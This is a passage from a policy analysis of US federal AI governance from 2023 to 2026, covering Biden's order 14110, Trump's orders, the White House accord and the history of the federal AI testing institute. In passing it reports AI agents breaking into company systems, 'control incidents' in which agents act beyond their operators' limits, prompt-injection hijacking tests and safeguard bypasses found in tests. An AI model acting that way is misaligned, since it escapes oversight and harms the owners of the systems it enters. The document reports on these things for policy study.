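Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report on such models. A company had to describe any current or planned training, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Until NIST wrote standards for those tests, the company had to report the results of any it had run on biological weapons, hacking, influence on real or virtual events and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

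The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, under which willfully refusing a request for information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The penalty made the reports compulsory, but a company didn't need permission or have to pass any test to train or release a model. A company that ran no tests had no results to report.

### What the threshold caught

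The order let the Commerce Department set the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

Training most language models of the time took about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training text. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 8.4 × 10^23.

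| Model | Training operations | Share of its threshold | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, largest version (2023) | 8.4 × 10^23 | Under 1 percent | No |
| GPT-4 (2023), by outside estimates | About 2 × 10^25 | About 20 percent | No |
| Hypothetical model: 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120 percent | Yes |
| ESM3, a protein model (2024) | About 10^24 | About 1,000 percent of the biological limit | Yes |

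The general threshold probably covered no model on the market when Biden signed the order. Meta's largest model of July 2024 still reached less than 40 percent of it. But companies had to report while they were planning or training a model, so officials could have learned of a much larger system months before the public did.

The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that size would take about 11.6 days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs might achieve 40 percent of capacity and so take about 29 days. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision then common in training, so the threshold amounted to about 100,000 chips in one data center.

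Counting operations let a company tell in advance whether it had to report. But operations are a rough proxy for danger. Someone could give a released model dangerous skills with a little extra training and stay far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Algorithms also improve, so later developers could get the same abilities from fewer operations. The order allowed for this by telling the department to update the conditions regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized it.

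### The national security memorandum

NSM-25, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024, covered the military and intelligence agencies that order 13960 had left out. It directed them to adopt frontier models faster, protect the chip supply chain and help American developers guard their work against foreign spies. An accompanying framework forbade certain uses of AI, such as suppressing lawful speech or removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

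The memorandum gave the new federal testing institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before release, and asked other agencies to assess nuclear and cyber risks. Testing remained voluntary for the companies. Biden's staff had used a defense law a year earlier to require reports, but they still didn't claim the power to require access to the models. The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

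### How much Biden took from Trump

Some people describe order 14110 as largely a continuation of Trump's first-term policy, which would mean the 2025 repeal reversed his own ideas. The wording partly supports that description.

| Subject | First Trump term | Biden's order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Order 13859: "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems" |
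| Security | Order 13960: resilience against "adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation" | "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications" |
| Rights | Order 13960: "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties" | "civil rights, civil liberties, equity, and justice for all" |
| Workers | Order 13859: "skills to develop and apply AI technologies" | "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining" |
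| Foreign policy | Order 13859: "opens markets for American AI industries" | "ensure that AI benefits the whole world" |

The texts are similar on trust and security but differ more on workers and foreign policy. They use the same phrase about rights in different ways. Trump's orders tell agencies to respect existing law and never mention discrimination, although Vought's memo does. Biden's order says AI has deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and calls for "rigorous regulation".

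Both administrations drew on a vocabulary that engineers and international bodies already used, so similar wording doesn't prove that Biden's staff borrowed from Trump's. In 2019, the Trump administration endorsed principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that call for AI to be "robust, secure and safe".

The earlier laws and orders that Order 14110 drew on are better evidence. The order took its definition of AI from the 2020 Act and built on the NIST framework that the Act had required. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. With that instruction, Biden extended a policy of his two predecessors. The instruction relied on an order about foreign use of cloud services that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, under a national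 emergency that Obama had declared in 2015.

The claim is therefore mostly right about government use of AI, research, standards and foreign hackers. It is wrong about the requirement that developers report on their models, which had no precedent in Trump's first term. His first term also had nothing like the order's program on equity and labor.

Official texts are good evidence of what a president was willing to sign, but much weaker evidence of what agencies did. Order 13859 gave OMB 180 days to issue its guidance to regulators, but OMB took 645. Agencies' plans for following the guidance then came due under Biden, as the law firm Wiley anticipated in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*. When Christie Lawrence and two colleagues at Stanford looked for public evidence in 2022, they could confirm compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the requirements in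 Trump's two orders and a related statute. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, but order 13960 required most of them to publish inventories.

Biden's OMB was quicker, publishing draft guidance on agencies' own use of AI two days after he signed order 14110. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) explains how the office responded to comments before issuing the final memorandum on March 28, the last day the order allowed. Meeting that deadline doesn't show that agencies changed how they used AI.

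### The case against the order

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said the order imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump's texts later repeated both charges. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for AI free of "engineered social agendas", and the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

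The word "paralyze" is hard to reconcile with what the order required of developers. Only companies training very large models or running very large computing clusters had to report, and most smaller firms had no new duties. The order did not require a license or let the government block a release. When Trump revoked it, Government Technology noted that some experts thought it regulated too little.

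Critics had more reason to worry about what it might lead to. Officials were to take steps to make parts of NIST's voluntary risk framework mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The definition of red-teaming also included tests for "discriminatory outputs", so NIST's standards could have brought social questions into the security reports. Companies that disliked either prospect had grounds to object before any agency acted.

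The legal objection was that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies, and Biden was using it to supervise a civilian technology in peacetime. Defenders replied that the government had long used the act to survey industries, and that it needed to know about models that could help build weapons. A one-time survey would have been easier to defend than the permanent reporting Biden ordered. Trump had invoked the act in 2020 to get ventilators made, but he was ordering production, which was the act's original purpose, so his use of it doesn't settle whether the act covers safety tests on software.

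Congress could have removed the doubt by passing a short reporting law, but it didn't. Trump revoked the whole order, including the security reporting requirement, on his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on that requirement.

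## The official texts since January 2025

In January 2025, Trump stopped requiring AI developers to submit reports. He has not replaced that requirement, and his own texts since then have imposed no general duty on developers. But in June 2026 he asked them to let the government examine some models before release, which is much closer to what Biden wanted. Trump made both decisions, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the shift.

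| Text | Main risks named | Who must act | Duties on companies | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14148, January 20, 2025 | None from AI | Agencies | None; ended the reports | Undoing Biden's policies |
| Order 14179, January 23, 2025 | Losing the lead, politically biased AI | White House advisers, OMB | None | Global dominance |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Losing a race, weapons, hacking, unpredictable systems | Agencies | None directly; conditions on contractors | Winning the race |
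| Order 14409, June 2026 | Hacking with AI, theft of US technology | Security agencies, Treasury | None (access is voluntary) | Cyber defense, global dominance |
| Order 14434, September 2026 | None | Agencies | None | The promise of the technology |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, models that misbehave | Six companies | Promises without a penalty | Safety and public trust |

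### The first week

Executive Order 14148 revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Its opening passage attacked his policies on diversity, the border and climate change. AI appeared only in the list of revoked documents, in the one line for order 14110.

Trump gave his reasons three days later, in Executive Order 14179. Its central aim is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, 2025). The order links dominance to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The only fault it mentions in AI systems is political bias.

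It also gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's memoranda on government AI and the president's advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. OMB finished ten days late and the advisers one day late. In Trump's first term, OMB had issued its guidance to regulators more than a year late. Either AI had become a higher priority or his staff had arrived better prepared.

### The Action Plan

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is a long list of recommendations to agencies on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. It doesn't bind companies or provide money. In the introduction, the White House describes a race with other countries and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the introduction with comments from the think tank's researchers.

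Much of the Plan is about removing obstacles to that goal. It calls for agencies to look for regulations to repeal, speed up permits for data centers and adopt a "try-first" attitude to AI. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary risk framework. But the Plan contains more about the dangers of advanced AI than order 14179 did.

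Its passages on evaluation cover two kinds of testing. The first checks whether a system works reliably. NIST would publish guidelines for agencies that test their own systems, and CAISI would hold meetings on testing methods at least twice a year. The second checks whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. CAISI would lead those tests "in partnership with" developers, and would also check foreign models for hidden backdoors.

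The White House justified the weapons tests by arguing that American models are the most advanced, so the dangers found in them are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This argument gives even an official who completely trusts American companies a reason to test their models. It also makes testing easier to defend to people who see AI policy mainly as a contest with China.

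The White House conceded that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposed a research program on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The program would also cover ways to keep AI systems under control and make them harder to fool. The White House said unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Obama's council had also recommended research on long-term risks, but it was thinking of machines decades away, whereas by 2025 unpredictable AI was a practical problem for the military.

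The biosecurity passage is stricter. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. It asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Biden's order 14110 had started a screening policy for federally funded research, and in May 2025 Trump told his science office to revise or replace that policy. The government can attach such a condition to its grants without a new law, but a privately funded laboratory could still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

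LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the Plan's passages on interpretability and evaluation and argued that expertise to guard against these risks should be a bipartisan priority. The Plan therefore suggests that the second Trump administration paid some attention to AI safety before 2026. The administration kept the parts of AI safety policy that served national security and dropped those about discrimination and misinformation. But the Plan did not indicate that any test result might be a reason to delay a model's release.

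### Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of the order's clauses are about defending computer networks.

| Clause | Who acts | What the clause does | Deadline |
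|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody in particular | Commits the government to work with companies and avoid "overly burdensome regulation" | None |
| 2(a), 2(b) | Committee on National Security Systems, Pentagon | Puts the defense of military and intelligence networks first | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Homeland Security | Requires directives to civilian agencies; extends defensive tools to states, rural hospitals, small banks and utilities | July 2 |
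| 2(d) | Treasury, with security agencies | Creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share and fix software flaws | July 2 |
| 2(e) | OMB | Looks for grant money for tools that find such flaws | July 2 |
| 2(f) | Federal personnel office | Widens hiring of cybersecurity specialists | August 1 |
| 3(a) | Treasury and security agencies | Creates classified tests of models' hacking ability | August 1 |
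| 3(b) | The same agencies, with developers | Creates a voluntary system of early access | August 1 |
| 3(c) | Nobody | Denies that section 3 authorizes licensing | None |
| 4 | Attorney general | Makes prosecuting people who hack with AI a priority | None |
| 5 | Nobody | Provides no new money and gives nobody a right to sue | None |

Section 3, which matters most to developers, creates a category of "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the agencies set using the classified tests. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify.

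Testing for hacking ability measures danger more directly than Biden's count of training operations. It can catch a small model that is very good at breaking into networks while excluding a huge one that isn't. But someone has to test the model first, and because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't judge whether it is sensible. The definition is also narrower than Biden's, which included help with biological weapons and models that evade human control. It would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

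Under the voluntary system, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can then choose those partners with officials.

Those 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be long before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on October 1 and to everyone on December 1. The government could start its tests on September 1, three months before the public got the model. But 30 days is a maximum, so one day would also fit the wording. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days.

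Early access could help software owners find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model, and the clearinghouse is supposed to distribute the fixes. Anthropic was already releasing its Mythos model this way. On the day Trump signed the order, the company said it had added 150 organizations to the small group with access, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, but it required nothing of them, so their praise is weak evidence that it will work.

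Nothing in section 3 lets the government stop a release. If the NSA found that a model could disable a power grid, officials could warn the developer, strengthen their own networks and ask for a delay. Clause 3(c) states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That denial governs only how officials may interpret one section of one order, so it doesn't stop Congress from creating a licensing system or a later president from trying to. It also doesn't mention compulsory reporting, which Biden had required. In practice, it reassures companies that agencies won't gradually turn a voluntary arrangement into a permit requirement.

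The clause on criminals is also narrower than it may sound. It covers people who use AI agents to break into systems. Federal hacking law generally requires prosecutors to prove intent, so it fits poorly when a company's agent breaks into someone else's network during a test without being told to.

Biden's NSM-25 had also relied on voluntary testing, so the June order returned to his method after 16 months. The main change is in who leads the testing. Biden and Trump's own Action Plan both gave that role to the Commerce Department's institute, now called CAISI. Order 14409 gives it to the Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department, and doesn't mention CAISI by name.

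### A new name and an accord

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text of order 14434, the renaming order of September 29, 2026. According to Trump, the old name no longer suited systems that "amplify human ingenuity". The science adviser had until November 28 to propose a new legal definition, but the order doesn't require him to publish it.

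Arnold & Porter reports that NIST posted a notice that it was changing its terminology. The firm also reports that Trump wrote on October 8 that the White House considers people who keep the old term "THE ENEMY". The order contains no penalty for keeping the old term.

The White House accord of the same day is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out its four commitments:

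1. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and will prevent them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acts on them.

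The design comes from corporate finance, where managers keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again and a board committee supervises. But financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards that the companies they audit didn't write. The accord contains no detailed standards, and its signatories promised to meet regularly to develop them.

None of the four commitments includes reporting the findings to the government or the public, or defines how dangerous a model must be before a company has to hold it back. Unlike order 14409, the accord covers the "alignment" of models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Crowell & Moring mention recent break-ins by AI agents as one cause of the growing concern about safety.

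Trump's commitments resemble those that companies made to Biden. Apple joined the Biden commitments in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies, according to a White House fact sheet (2024). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed both sets, while Amazon and Microsoft signed only the first. Trump's version leaves out the earlier promises to mark AI-generated content and inform governments, but adds the auditor and the board committee. Those additions could be more useful than some of the earlier promises, because an outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor.

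The White House met the signatories again on December 3, and CNA carries the dates from its statement:

- **By December 31, 2026:** each company forms the internal team, hires the outside auditor and announces how it will put its controls into effect.
- **By January 31, 2027:** each company has minimum standards for those controls.
- **Also by January 31, 2027:** a board committee meets to review compliance, though the companies only "aim" to do this on time.

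The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This order may be reasonable, since auditors might help write good standards, but the first audits can't show much until the standards exist. The December statement also repeated an official assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the codes that protect data, posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

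Another official text should follow in early 2027, since Trump gave his new task force 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter.

Crowell & Moring read the September accord as a move in the opposite direction from June, when Trump had invited the government to examine models. The accord does differ in leaving the checking to the companies and the auditors they pay. But it didn't cancel order 14409, and both texts are voluntary. A company could follow both by giving the NSA early access to a model and having its own auditor examine it too.

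### Can companies police themselves?

The administration's first reason for preferring voluntary rules is competition with China. It argues that if American companies have to wait for permission or file reports while Chinese companies don't, the United States could lose its lead, and with it the power to set standards for everyone. Its second reason is distrust of regulators. The Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It also says that order 14110 "foreshadowed" an onerous regime, a more careful charge than the later claim that Biden had tried to paralyze the industry. A December 2025 order on state AI laws, summarized in Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*, likewise aims for a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

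The argument about China is strongest against rules that cause long delays. A licensing system that held up each model for six months could erase most of a company's lead over a close rival. Requiring a company to hand over test results it already has would reduce that lead much less. The administration's texts rarely make this distinction, and they contain no estimate of how much the reports required under Biden slowed companies down.

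The administration supports some binding rules. It restricts chip exports and wants to make DNA screening a condition of federal grants. It is much more willing to impose rules when it sees the danger as coming from a foreign enemy or a criminal than from an American company's own product.

An obvious objection is that nobody can enforce a company's promise to police itself. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. But a company has the most to gain from breaking its promise when it is under pressure to release a model before a competitor, which is exactly when the promise matters. If it does break the promise, other signatories may feel they have to follow. The accord also can't make a developer hire an auditor if that developer never signed.

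A company that broke its promises could still face indirect penalties. It could be sued for deceptive practices, and Arnold & Porter add that shareholder law could also apply. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a publicly traded company such as Meta or Nvidia seriously misled investors about its safety controls. These routes work better against a plainly missed deadline, such as hiring an auditor by December 31, than against a promise of "robust" controls, which would be hard to prove broken.

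They also depend on someone choosing to sue. The Federal Trade Commission is the main federal agency that pursues deceptive business practices, and its chairman helps lead Trump's task force. He might use that position to press the companies, or he might be reluctant to punish those that signed an accord Trump had celebrated. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs wouldn't need his approval to sue.

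Companies can even get into legal trouble for cooperating. Crowell & Moring warn that meetings to set common standards may raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to slow down. A one-page accord can't protect such cooperation, but Congress could do so by statute.

The best defense of the accord is that the realistic alternative in September 2026 was no federal rule, since Congress had passed none in ten years. A voluntary system could start within weeks and give legislators experience with how such rules work. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report in the conservative Western Journal, quotes the signatories' statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The case for waiting will be stronger if the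 companies meet the December and January dates and publish what the auditors find, but nobody will be able to fine them if they miss those dates.

### The closest comparison: two memoranda on government AI

The OMB memoranda on agencies' own use of AI are easier to compare across presidents than orders and accords, which differ greatly in form, because each president issued one to the same agencies, about a year apart. Biden's version was M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), or M-25-21, replaced it on April 3, 2025.

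| Provision | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Within 60 days | Within 60 days | Kept |
| Board of senior officials in large agencies | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Kept |
| Yearly list of AI uses | Required | Required | Kept |
| National security systems | Excluded | Excluded | Kept |
| AI strategy from large agencies | Within 365 days | Within 180 days | Faster |
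| Uses that need extra safeguards | Two groups: those affecting safety and those affecting rights | One group: "high-impact" AI | Merged |
| Checks before use | Testing, impact assessment, independent review | Testing, impact assessment, independent review | Kept |
| Uses that fail the requirements | Agency must stop | Agency must stop | Kept |
| Deadline for the safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 | Later |
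| Human review for people a decision harms | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions | Kept |
| Unequal effects on different groups | Agency must measure and reduce them | No separate requirement | Dropped |
| Notice to people harmed, and a chance to opt out | Required, with exceptions | No separate requirement | Dropped |
| American products | No preference | Preferred, where the law allows | New |

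Seven of the 13 provisions are essentially the same. Under Trump's version, agencies must still protect civil rights and prevent unlawful discrimination, but they no longer have to look for unequal results that may be lawful. Under either memorandum, an agency that used AI to flag benefit claims for fraud would have to test the system. Only Biden's would have required the agency to measure whether the system wrongly flagged some racial groups more often, and to tell claimants when the system had counted against them.

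Brookings described the new memoranda as a sign of continuity. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, found M-25-21 similar to its predecessor but more flexible, with more left to each agency. The White House (2025), by contrast, presented the memoranda as removing "unnecessary bureaucracy" that had held back the government's use of AI. The text supports Brookings's description better than the White House's. But flexibility can change a good deal in practice, because each agency decides which of its systems count as high-impact, and those decisions don't appear in the memorandum.

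One reason for the continuity is that OMB had little choice about issuing such a memorandum. Young had based M-24-10 on order 14110 and two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. The statutes still required OMB to guide agencies after Trump revoked the order. Another reason is that Trump had approved many of the same ideas in his own order 13960, which M-25-21 cites. Comparing the memoranda can't separate these causes, since the law and the president's earlier preferences both favored continuity.

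### What became of Biden's program

The memoranda were only one part of Biden's program. The table below follows nine parts to early December 2026.

| Part of the program | What it rested on | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Trump revoked the order and did not replace the reports | Ended |
| Instructions on discrimination and workers' bargaining | Order 14110 | Trump revoked them; the Action Plan offers retraining instead | Ended |
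| AI testing institute | A Commerce Department decision | Became CAISI in June 2025 | Renamed |
| Memorandum on agencies' use of AI | Two statutes and order 14110 | Replaced by M-25-21 | Rewritten |
| Memorandum on buying AI | A statute and order 14110 | Replaced by M-25-22 | Rewritten |
| National security memorandum NSM-25 | The president's own authority | Replaced by NSPM-11 in June 2026 | Rewritten |
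| Voluntary commitments | The companies' word | Six companies signed the new accord | Rewritten |
| NIST risk framework | The National AI Initiative Act | The Action Plan called for deletions | Kept, with changes ordered |
| Pilot program giving researchers computing power | Order 14110 and existing science funds | The Action Plan proposed to build on it | Kept |

Some of these marks are debatable. Nobody formally canceled the 2023 commitments, so they could count as kept. The mark "rewritten" covers both M-24-10, which changed little, and NSM-25, whose replacement gives much less guidance on rights. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, judged in *White House Issues Sweeping Directives to Transform Federal AI Use and Procurement* that the memoranda on use and purchasing both kept much of Biden's focus on safeguards.

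The pattern partly fits the prediction that statutes make policies last. Everything a statute required has survived in some form. The reports were also based on a statute, the Defense Production Act, but it only allowed the president to demand information, so Trump could stop asking without breaking the law. Whether a policy lasts apparently depends on whether Congress has required it or only permitted it.

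But the testing institute and the national security memorandum survived without a statute to protect them. Trump changed them instead of abolishing them, because his administration also wanted to test models and bring AI into the military.

Seven of the nine remained, but the change was bigger for developers than that count makes it look, because the reports were the only part of the program that a company could be prosecuted for ignoring.

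## A case history: the federal AI testing institute

The federal AI testing institute has survived a change of president and two changes of name without a statute to protect it, and its staff still test frontier models. But since April 2026, with no change of president, it has lost two directors, the administration has stopped it from publishing its model assessments, and the White House has taken a bigger part in running it.

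### An office without a statute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department used its existing powers to set up the institute inside NIST without a vote in Congress, and a later commerce secretary could have closed it just as easily.

NIST suited the job because it specializes in measurement and mostly leaves regulation to others. A company could show a model to NIST's scientists without handing evidence to an agency that might fine it. But the institute couldn't demand access to a model, delay its release or order the developer to fix it.

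The institute was supposed to develop tests for advanced models, write guidelines on safety and security, and find ways to authenticate AI-generated content. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, reports that the institute had an initial budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other groups. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results, which included ways around the model's safeguards.

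Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, within weeks of Trump's inauguration. The administration left the institute out of that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). It had also begun dismissing recently hired workers across the government, which particularly threatened the institute because it was barely a year old. But the institute kept some of its most experienced people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI before joining under Biden, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026.

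### A new name and a new mission

The office's new name nearly kept the word "safety". In late May 2025, the administration was planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, Axios reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still described its work in terms of safety. He wanted it to answer questions such as "Is this a safe model?" but said the government would not regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

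A week later, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The charge was odd because the office being renamed had never had the power to regulate anyone.

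The new mission statement has changed little since, apart from the wording that order 14434 required. The version on the office's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, differs from the founding mission mainly in which risks it covers and how much attention it gives foreign rivals.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
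| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Access to American models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Foreign models | Not a central task | Test their abilities, security flaws and hidden backdoors |
| Standards | Guidelines on safety, security and authentic content | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
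| Work abroad | Build cooperation on AI safety | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and secure US dominance of standards |

The basic method stayed the same, with companies volunteering their models and government scientists testing them for dangerous abilities. Individual rights disappeared from the list of risks, which fits the administration's other texts on AI. The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks seemed to leave little room for work on loss of control over AI, which many people still considered hypothetical in mid-2025. But the mission didn't forbid such work, and the office returned to it in 2026 after AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

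At the end of May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name too and said the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, as The National (2026) reported. That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page still uses the old initials for some of the office's earlier work.

### What CAISI has done

CAISI's best-known publication is its 2025 comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the study also covered what DeepSeek's models might mean for national security. One test measured whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it was working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions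 than agents built on the American models.

NIST's page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The 2024 tests of Claude revealed weaknesses in an American product to the public, while these two reports cover foreign products. Two reports are too few to establish a policy, but they fit the new mission.

CAISI also continued to test American models. By the spring of 2026 it had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing them and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Transformer's sources said in July that testing continued despite the removal.

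Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.2 until June 16, so either the ban came late in the month or it had exceptions. Members of Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 news report. Without the assessments, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI is finding serious problems or whether companies are fixing them.

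CAISI still published guidance. On October 16 it issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for network defense. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set. The term covers an agent that decides by itself to move money, but not one that moves money because an attacker hid instructions in a web page.

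The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. They also say companies should be able to cut off an agent quickly, and should start or resume a training run only when their leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk. Biden's order 14110 described a similar danger, that of a model evading human control. Although "safety" had been removed from the office's name, it was working on one of the main subjects its founders had in mind. The year's incidents were probably the reason for this work.

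CAISI's role alongside the security agencies is less clear. Order 14409 gave classified tests of hacking ability to other agencies, while CAISI's mission is to lead unclassified ones. The two kinds of test could complement each other, since CAISI can work openly with company engineers and the NSA can compare a model's abilities with what it knows about foreign hackers. But if the most worrying results come from classified tests, CAISI may have little say in what the government does about them.

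CAISI's influence was already limited. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block it in 2026, and that the results apparently had little effect on the decision. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told AP that the growth of company-run and outside testing leaves the mission of government evaluators unclear. The White House accord adds to this uncertainty because it requires outside auditors but gives CAISI no part in checking their work.

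### Who runs it

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, a technology news site. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP reported in November that officials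 at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and neither shows that anyone changed a test result. A closer link to the White House could help CAISI, which has lacked influence, get its findings to the people who make decisions. Some people told AP that it could also bring more money. But officials who depend on the president's staff may find it harder to publish an awkward result about a company the president favors, or a reassuring one about a company he dislikes.

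### Money and staff

CAISI's budget is small for an office that is supposed to examine the products of some of the world's richest companies. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, about the same as its initial budget.

| Source of money | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Appropriation plus a federal technology loan | About $15 million | Available in 2026 |
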